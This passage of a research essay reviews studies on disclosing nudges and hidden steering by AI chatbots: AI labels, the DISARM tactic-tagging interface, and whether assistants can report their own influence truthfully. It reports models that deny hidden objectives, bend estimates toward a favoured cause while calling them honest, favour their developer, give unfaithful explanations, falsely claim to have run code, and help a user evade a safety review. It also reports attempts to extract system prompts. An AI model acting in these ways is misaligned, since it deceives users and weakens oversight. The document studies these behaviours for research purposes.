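A further problem is that in nearly all experiments with real consequences, the researcher is also the choice architect. In many of them, the default benefits the researcher, typically because participants answer extra questions unpaid. Participants on online panels depend on researchers to approve their work and sometimes to pay them. When a notice makes it clearer what the researcher wants, participants have a reason to comply that supermarket shoppers would not have. Michaelsen recommends that researchers work with outside organisations, so that someone else does the nudging.

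He also suggests trying methods other than a written notice, such as making the nudge itself stand out more or letting people see the same choice in two different layouts. A notice shows that whoever arranged the choice is willing to be open about it, so people may forgive the nudge. They might react worse if they spotted the nudge themselves and suspected they weren't meant to.

### What the pooled results add

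Bruns, Fillon and colleagues searched for studies published up to July 2024 and collected 117 effects from 15,855 participants. On average, disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones (Hedges' *g* = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 0.2 counts as small. The researchers found no clear effect of disclosure on how people felt about the nudge, its author or the choice.

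The positive average depends heavily on which studies are included. It was largest, at 0.23, among studies outside the usual fields of health, food, environment and charity, and several of these used notices that explicitly asked people to help the researchers. Studies whose methods were registered in advance averaged only 0.04. When Bruns, Fillon and colleagues looked only at studies with a control group that was not nudged, they found no difference between open and hidden nudges. Their early draft, which covered 21 publications, put the average at 0.07, with an interval that included zero.

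Researchers publish striking results more readily than dull ones, and the statistical corrections for this give different results. Two of them move the average below zero, to −0.09 and −0.04, with intervals that include zero. Another raises it to 0.40. The interval around −0.09 extends down to −0.27, so a typical loss as large as the fall in donations that Gråd and colleagues found, about a quarter of a standard deviation, remains possible under that correction. The interval around −0.04 excludes a loss that large. A loss that is small by the standards of psychology can still remove most of a nudge's effect, because that effect is small too.

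Defaults account for 88% of the effects, which limits what we can infer about nudges that depend on wording or order. The nine effects from nudges that changed the information people received averaged −0.06, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.06, so there was neither the gain found for defaults nor a clear loss. Only one study in Michaelsen's review disclosed a nudge based on the order of a list. Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed British shoppers products sorted by carbon footprint, and telling shoppers about the sorting did not change its effect. But this was one of the studies in which many participants misunderstood the notice.

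Newer work has begun to test personalized nudges. *Being transparent about personalization* (2026) reports on "just-in-time" nudges toward healthier food in an online shop, some of them tailored to the individual. The study found no indication that disclosure made the nudges less effective, and participants did not feel less free or more inclined to resist. But the tailored nudges worked no better than the general ones, so the study can't show what happens when people learn that someone has tailored an effective nudge to them.

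### Finding out afterwards

The timing of a disclosure seems to affect trust more than behaviour, at least in the few experiments that measured both. Michaelsen reports that telling people about a nudge in advance did not change their opinion of the choice architect in a study by Paunov and co-authors or in one of his own. People who learned of the nudge only after choosing thought worse of the choice architect in an experiment by Steffel and colleagues and in another of Michaelsen's.

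People sometimes react badly to advance notice. In one experiment by Paunov and co-authors, people who read a notice beforehand felt more deceived, perhaps because it gave them the idea that they were being deceived, but the effect did not appear in the team's next study. Other researchers found that advance notice increased feelings of pressure slightly or not at all.

The advance directives show that people may keep their choice even when they learn about the default afterwards. Once told, participants filled in the form again with nothing ticked. Of those who had started with the comfort default, 47.3% now chose comfort, compared with 36.3% of those who had started with the opposite default. This 11.0-point gap is about two-thirds of the original, although participants had been told that another group had the opposite default and could change their answers with almost no effort. Some may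 have wanted to stay consistent with what they had said a few minutes earlier. The forms were also hypothetical, and people might reconsider a real one more carefully.

If late disclosure leaves most choices in place but damages trust, a choice architect who keeps quiet could gain extra compliance now and lose trust later. The experiments do not show how much that loss would matter. They measured opinions of a researcher or an imagined company that participants would probably never deal with again, and they tested only defaults. In surveys, people say they prefer open interventions to hidden ones, but most of these surveys compared different kinds of intervention, such as automatic enrolment as an organ donor and information about the benefits of enrolling. Someone who prefers the information may care about openness, or may just dislike automatic enrolment.

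Users keep coming back to an assistant, so they have more opportunity than survey participants to act on lost trust. If the developer's hidden late-night rule leaked, every user who had followed the assistant's advice to wait until morning would learn afterward that they had been nudged.

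## Does disclosure cancel the effect of steering in a chat?

Disclosure can remove much of the effect of steering in a chat, but only if users learn more than that they are talking to a machine. Labels identifying the speaker as an AI usually changed little. When people learned what a chatbot was trying to make them believe, its effect fell by about half in one large experiment and by almost four-fifths in another. Researchers rarely find reductions that large when they disclose a default.

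The developer in the resignation case could tell the user at least four things:

- that the speaker is an AI: "An AI wrote this reply."
- that it means to persuade: "This assistant is trying to influence your decision."
- what it aims at: "Its instructions are to get you to wait until morning."
- which tactic a sentence uses: "The phrase 'keeping your options open' makes staying sound better than leaving."

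The user almost certainly knows the first already. The second and third provide type transparency, and the fourth comes close to token transparency.

### Labels that say an AI is speaking

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label telling users this in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. They instructed the chatbot to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that goal.

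Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. The results rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

People had noticed the label, since 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But they learned nothing new from it, because 98% or 99% of every group said they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label wrongly remembered one.

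Readers learn more from a label on a written message, because they often can't guess the author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message, written by a language model, that argued for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that the author was an "expert AI model", another that it was a human policy expert, and a third read nothing about the author. Only 31% of the third group thought an AI had written the message.

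The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The estimated gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, so a plainer label might reduce the messages' effect slightly more.

Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. However, Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message do not reliably show how much it changes their views.

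Labels have a different effect on images. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that something happened and loses most of that value if a machine made it, whereas the quality of an argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

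### Warnings that the AI may be biased

A developer can also warn users that an AI may be biased without saying in which direction. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and co-authors tested such a warning with writing assistants that suggest how to finish a sentence. Williams-Ceci says in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that Gmail and Google Docs already offer these suggestions.

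*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about contested public issues. Some participants got suggestions that favoured one side. For instance, a person writing about whether the death penalty should be legal might see text arguing against it, according to Scientific American. In a survey afterwards, these participants' attitudes had moved toward the AI's side, even among people who had used none of the suggested text. Most did not notice the bias or its influence on them. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, so the suggestions may have worked partly as a nudge.

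The researchers warned some participants before they wrote and informed others afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift in participants' attitudes. The researchers call this concerning because they had modelled the messages on those in real AI applications (quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*).

One likely reason is that users who read such a warning still have to work out which way the suggestions are biased and how far those suggestions have already shifted their opinion. A developer that tells its users "our assistant may sometimes influence your decisions" is giving this kind of warning, and on this evidence should not expect it to reduce the influence.

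Naming a political bias seems to have more effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model persuaded people less when they had learned of such a bias. They were also less likely to call the model persuasive (a drop of 0.31 standard deviations with the stronger of two messages), less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again, and slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general. The study measured persuasion by whether people still agreed with a misconception after talking to the model, so the message had the drawback of making them harder to correct.

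### Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told a third group the chatbot's aim before the chat. This group's card had the same AI label, followed by "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card also included the policy the chatbot would defend, a notice that the chatbot had instructions not to mention its goal, a quotation from those instructions, and an explanation that it would use facts, data and expert opinions. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner during the chat repeated that the AI was instructed to change their opinion.

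Among people given the fuller disclosure, support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Compared with the AI label alone, the fuller disclosure reduced the shift by 6.83 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). About 50% of the shift therefore remained, assuming support would have stayed the same without a conversation. The disclosure was estimated to reduce the shift for all 60 policies in the experiment.

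People who knew the aim looked harder for flaws in the arguments, found the chatbot more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder toward it on a 100-point scale. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it. They did not become noticeably angrier or cut the chat short, and on average they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no card (3.4 against 3.0).

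The card revealed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Participants may have resented the secrecy more than the attempt to persuade them. That would help a developer willing to drop the secrecy, because it would have less to admit in its notice. The conditions also favoured disclosure, since few people will spend ten seconds reading the same card every day, and the effect may fade as they get used to it.

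Disclosing a chatbot's aim does not always reduce its influence so much. The chatbot that promoted sponsored books in the study by Salvi and colleagues remained almost as effective when the researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled the books. Part of the difference may arise because readers can judge a free book from its description, whereas few people can check a statistic about tax policy in the middle of a chat. Nobody has tested this explanation.

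### Debates in which the aim is obvious

Some chatbots persuade people without hiding much. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had a chatbot argue against it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises the result as a large and durable fall in belief. When the researchers had the model try to persuade people without giving counterevidence, the effect disappeared.

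In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) repeated the debate with 955 people and added other beliefs that most experts reject. After two rounds, confidence in a conspiracy theory had fallen by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Whether participants were told they were talking to an AI or to an "expert" made no significant difference.

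Boissin and colleagues do not report telling participants in advance that the model would try to change their minds. But a person who has just explained why they believe something, and then reads one objection after another, can hardly miss the purpose. Both the aim and the means are easy to see, which is what Hansen and Jespersen ask of a transparent nudge. The debates give some evidence that open persuasion can work in a chat, even on people who start out disagreeing.

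They are also the setting in which an AI label has mattered most. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI. Beliefs fell by almost 6 points more among people whom the researchers had falsely told that their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected people to accept correction more readily from a machine, because it has no social standing to defend.

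Participants saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and in a statistical analysis this perception accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting sample. The excluded people resembled the others in initial belief, age and education, though.

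Health may be a special case. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label weakened corrections of health misinformation, though less so when the arguments were strong. But Ballot and colleagues compared telling people the truth with lying to them, rather than with telling them nothing. People who open ChatGPT or Claude know they are using an AI, so the developer has no advantage from such a lie to lose by telling them.

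### DISARM: naming the tactic in each reply

An interface called DISARM gives users the most detailed disclosure so far. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026) tested it on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot was a version of the harmful assistant from the PUPPET study, now running on a Google model. It had a hidden aim linked to the user's topic, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority, but at most one per reply, and it backed off when the user resisted.

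The researchers first tried a prototype on 12 people. These users rarely opened a panel that listed everything the chatbot had done so far, because they found it overwhelming, and they preferred short tags under the replies. The early chatbot was also so pushy that many of them noticed on their own that it was steering them, so the interface added little. For the main experiment, the researchers removed the panel and made the chatbot subtler.

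In the final version, a notice first appears in the middle of the screen after the chatbot's third reply. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social) and tags any earlier replies that used a tactic. After a short tutorial, the user can continue the chat. Later replies that contain a tactic also get a small tag. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it may be affecting the user, and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counts the tactics and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

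Before the chat, participants rated how true they thought eight statements were. They then picked a topic from those where their belief and confidence were lowest, and sent the chatbot seven to ten messages. On a 100-point scale, belief moved 15.30 points in the direction the chatbot was steering without DISARM and 3.30 points with it, or 78% less. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.10 points (95% confidence interval 7.91 to 16.28).

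The retained share is thus about 22%, but that may be too high. The calculation is based on the assumption that a conversation without a hidden aim would not change people's beliefs, but one of PUPPET's neutral assistants moved them by 3.45 points. The small shift that remained after disclosure may just be the ordinary effect of talking a question over.

The disclosures also changed what people thought of the chatbot. The table shows participants' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, given before they were officially told what the chatbot had been doing.

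| Rating | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| It was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| It was sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 |
| It was reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| It was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Its advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Its advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.76 |
| Its advice was well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.20 |
| Its advice was helpful | 4.74 | 3.70 |
| I plan to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

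Trust in the chatbot's character fell more than trust in its ability or people's intention to act on its advice. People's confidence in their own opinions rose by about 11 points whether or not they had seen the disclosures.

Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages that people with DISARM sent. About 40% went along with the conversation without resistance, 28% disputed the content of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Users who resisted less tended to shift further toward the chatbot's aim, but this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more. A disclosure can protect users even if they never mention it.

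Learning about the hidden aim after the chat helped less than learning about it during the chat. At the end, the researchers told everybody about the aim. People who had chatted without DISARM then lowered their rating of the advice's helpfulness to 4.09, but people who had seen the tags during the chat rated it at 3.29. Intention to act on the advice followed the same pattern, at 3.63 and 2.81. If the late-night rule leaked the next morning, some users would probably still value advice they would have discounted had they known about the rule at the time.

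The experiment shows that people can resist a harmful hidden aim when an interface exposes it, but it shows less about honest assistants. Every participant faced an assistant with a harmful aim, so it is unclear whether the tags would also have turned people against sound advice. The word "manipulative" is an accusation, and users might react quite differently to a note saying "this sentence encourages you to wait". The warning also came from the interface, which seemed designed to help the user, rather than from the assistant. An assistant that disclosed its own tactic might seem more honest, or users might wonder what else it was leaving out.

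Among participants who had used DISARM, agreement that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind also fell, from 4.61 to 4.18 by the end of the study. It barely changed in the other group, although those participants had learned about the manipulation too.

### Who could write the labels?

DISARM took each reply's tactic label from the chatbot's own plan. Before writing each reply, the model chose a tactic and an aim, and the interface displayed both. An outsider labeling a commercial assistant's replies would have only the text.

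Smith and colleagues tried to identify manipulation tactics from the text of replies and gave up. Two of them separately labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.352 to 0.486 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). A language model given the same task hardly agreed with them (0.010 to 0.106). Because even researchers who study manipulation had trouble agreeing on which replies contain a tactic, a browser extension will probably mislabel many of them.

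Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built an extension that uses a language model, by default from a different company than the chatbot's, to check each exchange for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery and overconfidence. A small label under each reply shows whether the model found anything. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this awareness did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour. One participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after seeing how often the replies were flattering.

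Most of the chip's warnings are about faults that a reader can find in the text. The developer's late-night rule is harder to catch, because "send it in the morning" is also ordinary good advice that an assistant might give without such a rule. An accurate, detailed disclosure of this steering would have to come from whoever can see the instructions or the model's plan.

### Do people discount only the aims they reject?

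The chat experiments also help test Hansen and Jespersen's idea that openness removes influence toward goals people reject and leaves influence toward goals they share. DISARM gives this idea only weak support, because its aims were harmful and most of the effect vanished, but no group met an aim it approved of. The policy chats allow a better comparison, since the chatbot pushed some people toward policies they already favoured. If the idea is right, disclosure should have made less difference to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant evidence that the effect of disclosure depended on people's initial support. This finding may not cover the change in support, because they present it alongside figures for anger and counterarguing, and their main text gives no separate estimate for that change. People who favour a policy can also still object to a secret attempt to make them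 favour it more.

The conspiracy debates are a problem for the other half of the explanation. Participants began by rejecting the conclusion the chatbot argued for, and they could see what it was doing, yet many moved toward that conclusion. Saying that they shared a deeper aim, believing what is true, doesn't solve the problem. Almost any influence that works through argument would then serve a shared aim, and we could no longer use the explanation to predict which influences still work after disclosure.

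A better explanation for most of the results is that disclosure weakens steering when it shows that a seemingly neutral adviser has an agenda. People give more weight to advice from a neutral source than from an advocate, and they are right to, because an advocate selects the facts. An AI label does not reveal an agenda, so it usually changes little. The card in the policy chats did reveal one, and people gave the same kind of facts about half as much weight. In the conspiracy debates, the chatbot argued for one side from the start, so people had no false impression of neutrality to correct. Consistent with this explanation, Ballot and colleagues found that the partner who seemed more neutral was also more persuasive.

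This account does not easily explain why people kept choosing sponsored books after a plain warning. Another weakness is that the researchers measured perceptions such as neutrality and suspicion after the conversation, so these may be effects of whether people were persuaded rather than causes.

The two views differ on how the 2 a.m. reply would affect a user who would welcome help in not acting rashly. On Hansen and Jespersen's view, that user would still listen after learning about the late-night rule. On the neutrality view, the user would take the remark about tiredness less seriously, because the developer had planned it for everyone who writes at that hour. The remark would keep some force, since it gives a real reason and the user can tell whether it is true. The flattering phrase about "keeping your options open" gives no such reason, so it would lose more of its force.

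Users in these experiments were never told that a chatbot was steering them for their own good. PUPPET included aims that favoured the user but kept them secret, and users in the conspiracy debates were not told of any aim. A direct test could give an assistant a benevolent aim, have it disclose that aim in neutral words to half of the users, and record what users in both groups do as well as what they believe. The steering would have to work without disclosure, which PUPPET's benevolent steering did not.

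### The disclosures compared

The results are in points on a 100-point scale unless the table says otherwise.

| What people learned | Experiment | What happened to the influence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No meaningful change (12.6 points without the label, 13.1 with it) |
| An "expert AI" wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | No significant change |
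| The debater is an AI, not an "expert" | Boissin and colleagues | No significant change |
| The debater is an AI, not a human (COVID-19) | Ballot and colleagues | Belief fell by about 7 points, compared with about 13 under the false human label |
| The writing suggestions may be biased | Williams-Ceci and co-authors | No significant reduction |
| The model is politically biased | *Perceived political bias in large language models* | Reduced |
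| The chatbot promotes certain books, which carry labels | Salvi and colleagues | No significant reduction |
| The chatbot's aim, method and secrecy | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Halved (12.6 points to 6.3) |
| The tactic and hidden aim in each reply | Smith and colleagues (DISARM) | Reduced by 78% (15.3 points to 3.3) |
| A benevolent aim | None of these | Unknown |

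## Can an assistant report its own steering truthfully?

A user who suspects that a reply favours one choice can ask the assistant, "Are you trying to talk me out of this, and why?", which is impossible with a nudge like the arrangement of food in a cafeteria. Bovens's in-principle token transparency requires that a watchful person could recognise each nudge, and a truthful answer would make that much easier. But assistants cannot yet be relied on to answer truthfully. Their explanations often omit what changed their answers, and their descriptions of their own habits mostly describe AI assistants in general.

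### What a true answer needs

To report its steering truthfully, an assistant needs access to whatever caused the wording of its reply, and the developer has to let it reveal that cause. Without that access, it has to say that it can't identify the cause rather than invent a plausible one. How difficult truthful reporting is depends on where the steering came from.

An instruction in the system prompt is the easiest kind of steering to report truthfully, because the model can read the text directly. The assistant can quote the late-night rule if the developer allows it, and otherwise can still say that it has instructions about late-night decisions which it may not share. Models differ in how readily they reveal such text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to obtain system prompts from several assistants, in which Claude was reluctant to share private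 instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied an approximation of its system prompt, one line at a time. A user who receives such a quotation can't tell whether it is exact or complete.

Quoting an instruction may also fail to explain its effect. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped an employee secretly get round a safety review. The paper traces this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold", which few readers would have connected with safety reviews.

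If the model had learned in training to be cautious about resignations, its instructions would contain nothing about this for it to quote. It might still be able to describe the tendency. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) cites experiments in which models described behaviour that researchers had trained into them, without being trained to report it.

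Automatic switches between models make truthful reporting even harder. If software passes the conversation to another model, the model asked about an earlier reply may not have written it. That model can only read the conversation, as a friend of the user could, and may not know about the switch. The system prompts in *Extreme Self-Preference* all identified the model within the first two lines, so a model that says which model it is may just be repeating its instructions. Software could also add an instruction for one reply and then delete it. The assistant could then truthfully say that it can't see such an instruction, but not that there never was one.

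### Do assistants admit to being AI?

Researchers have studied in some detail whether an assistant says it is an AI when asked, which is a simple question of honesty. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure by Design* that it always should. They asked six text models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 system prompts, and repeated each combination ten times.

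When the system prompt asked only for a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though Hume's EVI did so much less often. Giving the model a character, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, reduced the rate to under 50% in most models. Telling the model never to say it was an AI reduced the rate to below 1.5% in all of them. When "Always disclose you are AI when asked" was added to that prohibition, the rate still stayed below 25%.

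A later benchmark from the same British government institute, *RealityTest* (2026), used questions collected from 784 people in 49 countries. Only 31% asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. When asked directly, 17 text models admitted to being an AI between 8% and 92% of the time. The phrasing of the question explained more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). Claude Opus 4.6 admitted it nearly 90% of the time when it had no role to play, but less than 5% of the time after one sentence telling it not to. A developer who wanted to hide a late-night rule in the models tested could probably have done so by adding one line, though newer models may resist such instructions better.

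It is harder for an assistant to report its motives truthfully than to report that it is an AI. Whether it is an AI has the same correct answer in every conversation, so a developer can train the model to give that answer, and a grader can check it, without the model needing to examine itself. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" only because it was trained to.

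By contrast, the reason "send it in the morning" came first in one reply may involve the system prompt, the model's training and anything the user has written over three hours. Nobody has a list of correct explanations for such choices to train the model on. There may not even be a single step at which the advice shifted towards waiting. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint in a prompt acts as a slight bias that builds up, mostly silently, as the model reasons.

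### Do explanations mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing one thing in the prompt. If the change alters the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, by planting hints about the answer in 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9% for hints that encouraged agreement with a suggested answer. An earlier study found a rate of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

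Users mostly read the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning does. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answers. All these rates depend on how researchers count. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

He also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which the model DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A hint in a puzzle is very different from a late-night rule, but if the pattern holds for advice, an assistant would be least likely to mention steering meant to support the user's wellbeing.

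Models sometimes deny an influence outright. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that the estimate would settle a bet, which would send money to a good cause or a bad one depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, kept revising, and ended at 36 million. When it reached 48 million, the summary of its reasoning called that figure "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". In a similar run, a Qwen model openly wrote that it should aim for the good cause.

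Another of their tests resembles the resignation case. A user is considering a less interesting job at another company and asks for research on how much an interesting job matters. Claude models' answers changed with the companies the user mentioned, and tended to favour Anthropic. Most models never mentioned any bias, so a user who read only the reply would usually have had no warning, though Claude Fable 5 often noted a possible conflict of interest when the offer came from Anthropic. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of the companies.

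### How well do models know themselves?

A model might leave out an influence because it has no information about that influence. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that a model produces its explanation after the answer, in a separate computation. That computation may not use what led to the answer, and could construct a plausible story from the answer alone. People also construct plausible but false explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

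*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing for real self-knowledge by checking whether a model reports on itself better than another model that has read the same text. Most models seem to fail a version of this test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with measured behaviour in nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

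Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the predictions were just as good (0.28) when the same questions were about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did (0.35). Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. On evaluations of harmful behaviour, models predicted a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. A user who wants to know whether the assistant tends to delay people may therefore learn more by asking what AI assistants usually do.

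Some researchers test introspection more directly by altering a model's internal activity and asking whether it notices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models could not reliably tell these alterations from changes to their input text, so earlier successes may show only that models can detect that something is odd. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) induced a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that the model could learn to name without error. Without that training, the model, when asked about the state, reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

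A model's explanations still give some information about how it will behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they help other models predict its behaviour in similar cases. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edit to a text would change their answer, and then made the edit. The share of edits that changed the answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. However, *A Positive Case* found no clear trend with size among commercial models, and it reported a highly misleading explanation from Claude Opus 4.5.

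### What happens when someone asks directly

The evidence on hints and values concerns what models mention unprompted, and they might disclose more if asked directly. The closest test is *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Researchers asked it about its own behaviour in several kinds of conversation, for instance whether it had shifted a moral judgment toward the user's stated view. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random case of the behaviour as more suspicious than a random innocent case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

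The model's own answers averaged 0.776, so asking the model was much better than guessing but far from reliable. In one conversation, the model falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it.

Training helped a great deal. The researchers trained the same model, in a separate role called the observer, to answer questions about the assistant, using the assistant's actual behaviour to determine the correct answers. The observer scored 0.907, and the assistant's own answers to follow-up questions also improved, to 0.892. Two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer had some advantage in describing itself. But the study covered a single model and only yes-or-no questions. It therefore offers some hope that an assistant can truthfully answer "Are you trying to talk me out of this?", but little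 evidence about whether it can truthfully explain why.

An assistant must also be willing to report its steering. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers gave models a hidden objective, such as increasing bookings with American Airlines, and then interrogated them. When the ordinary model didn't reveal its objective, it almost always denied having one. A model trained to report honestly often withheld the details too, but it admitted that there was an objective. Even without the details, a user who saw that admission would know to read the advice more carefully.

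### Checking the answer from outside

The most direct check is to compare replies with and without an instruction. Karvonen and colleagues investigate surprising replies by editing the prompt and sampling 30 replies to each version. In one case, a model misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 replies, but changing two names in the code reduced that to 1 of 30. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. The developer in the resignation case could run the 2 a.m. conversation 30 times with the late-night rule and 30 times without it. If "send it in the morning" came first in 25 replies with the rule and 8 without, the rule would explain much of the advice, regardless of what the assistant said about it.

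Only someone who can edit the system prompt can delete an instruction to test whether it steers the assistant. Deleting it doesn't remove habits the model learned in training, so to test for those, the developer would need a version of the model without the relevant training.

Outsiders can compare replies to users whose conversations differ in only one respect, as Betley and colleagues did with company names. A researcher could repeat the same conversation many times at 2 a.m. and at 2 p.m., since a single pair of replies might differ by chance. A consistent difference would suggest a rule about the hour, even one that isn't visible to the answering model. This method misses steering that affects everyone equally. Comparing a model's replies to users with its independent judgments of the same cases can partly fill this gap. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026)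 made this comparison for seven models and found that their replies to users were more agreeable or more non-committal than those judgments.

Neither comparison shows whether the steering changes what anyone thinks or does. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign users to replies with or without the rule, then measure their beliefs and whether they send the email. Counting manipulative phrases is a poor substitute, as the detectors in the PUPPET study showed. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), such phrases appeared in 30.3% of replies when researchers explicitly steered the model towards them and 8.8% when they did not. Yet appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change.

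The table applies these checks to answers the assistant might give at 2 a.m.

| The assistant's answer | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| "No, I'm just helping with the email." | Replies with and without the rule refute this if the rule makes them favour waiting |
| "I have instructions to slow down late-night decisions." | The system prompt settles it; a difference between 2 a.m. and 2 p.m. gives outsiders indirect support |
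| "I suggested waiting because you sounded tired." | The reason is doubtful if the advice survives when researchers remove the signs of tiredness, but disappears when they remove the rule |
| "I left out the notice deadline because it didn't seem relevant." | This is doubtful if replies without the rule usually mention the deadline |
| "My wording won't affect your decision." | A randomised comparison of what users do can refute this for users on average, but not for this user |
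| "My developer only wants you to sleep." | None of these checks; only the developer's records could help |

Even a perfectly honest assistant may be unable to give the last answer. Unless the system prompt gives the reason for the rule, the assistant can't determine whether the developer cares about sleep or about return visits. It could truthfully tell the user, "My instructions are to encourage people to wait at this hour. I don't know why my developer wrote them."

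## What do AI developers disclose about steering users for their own good?

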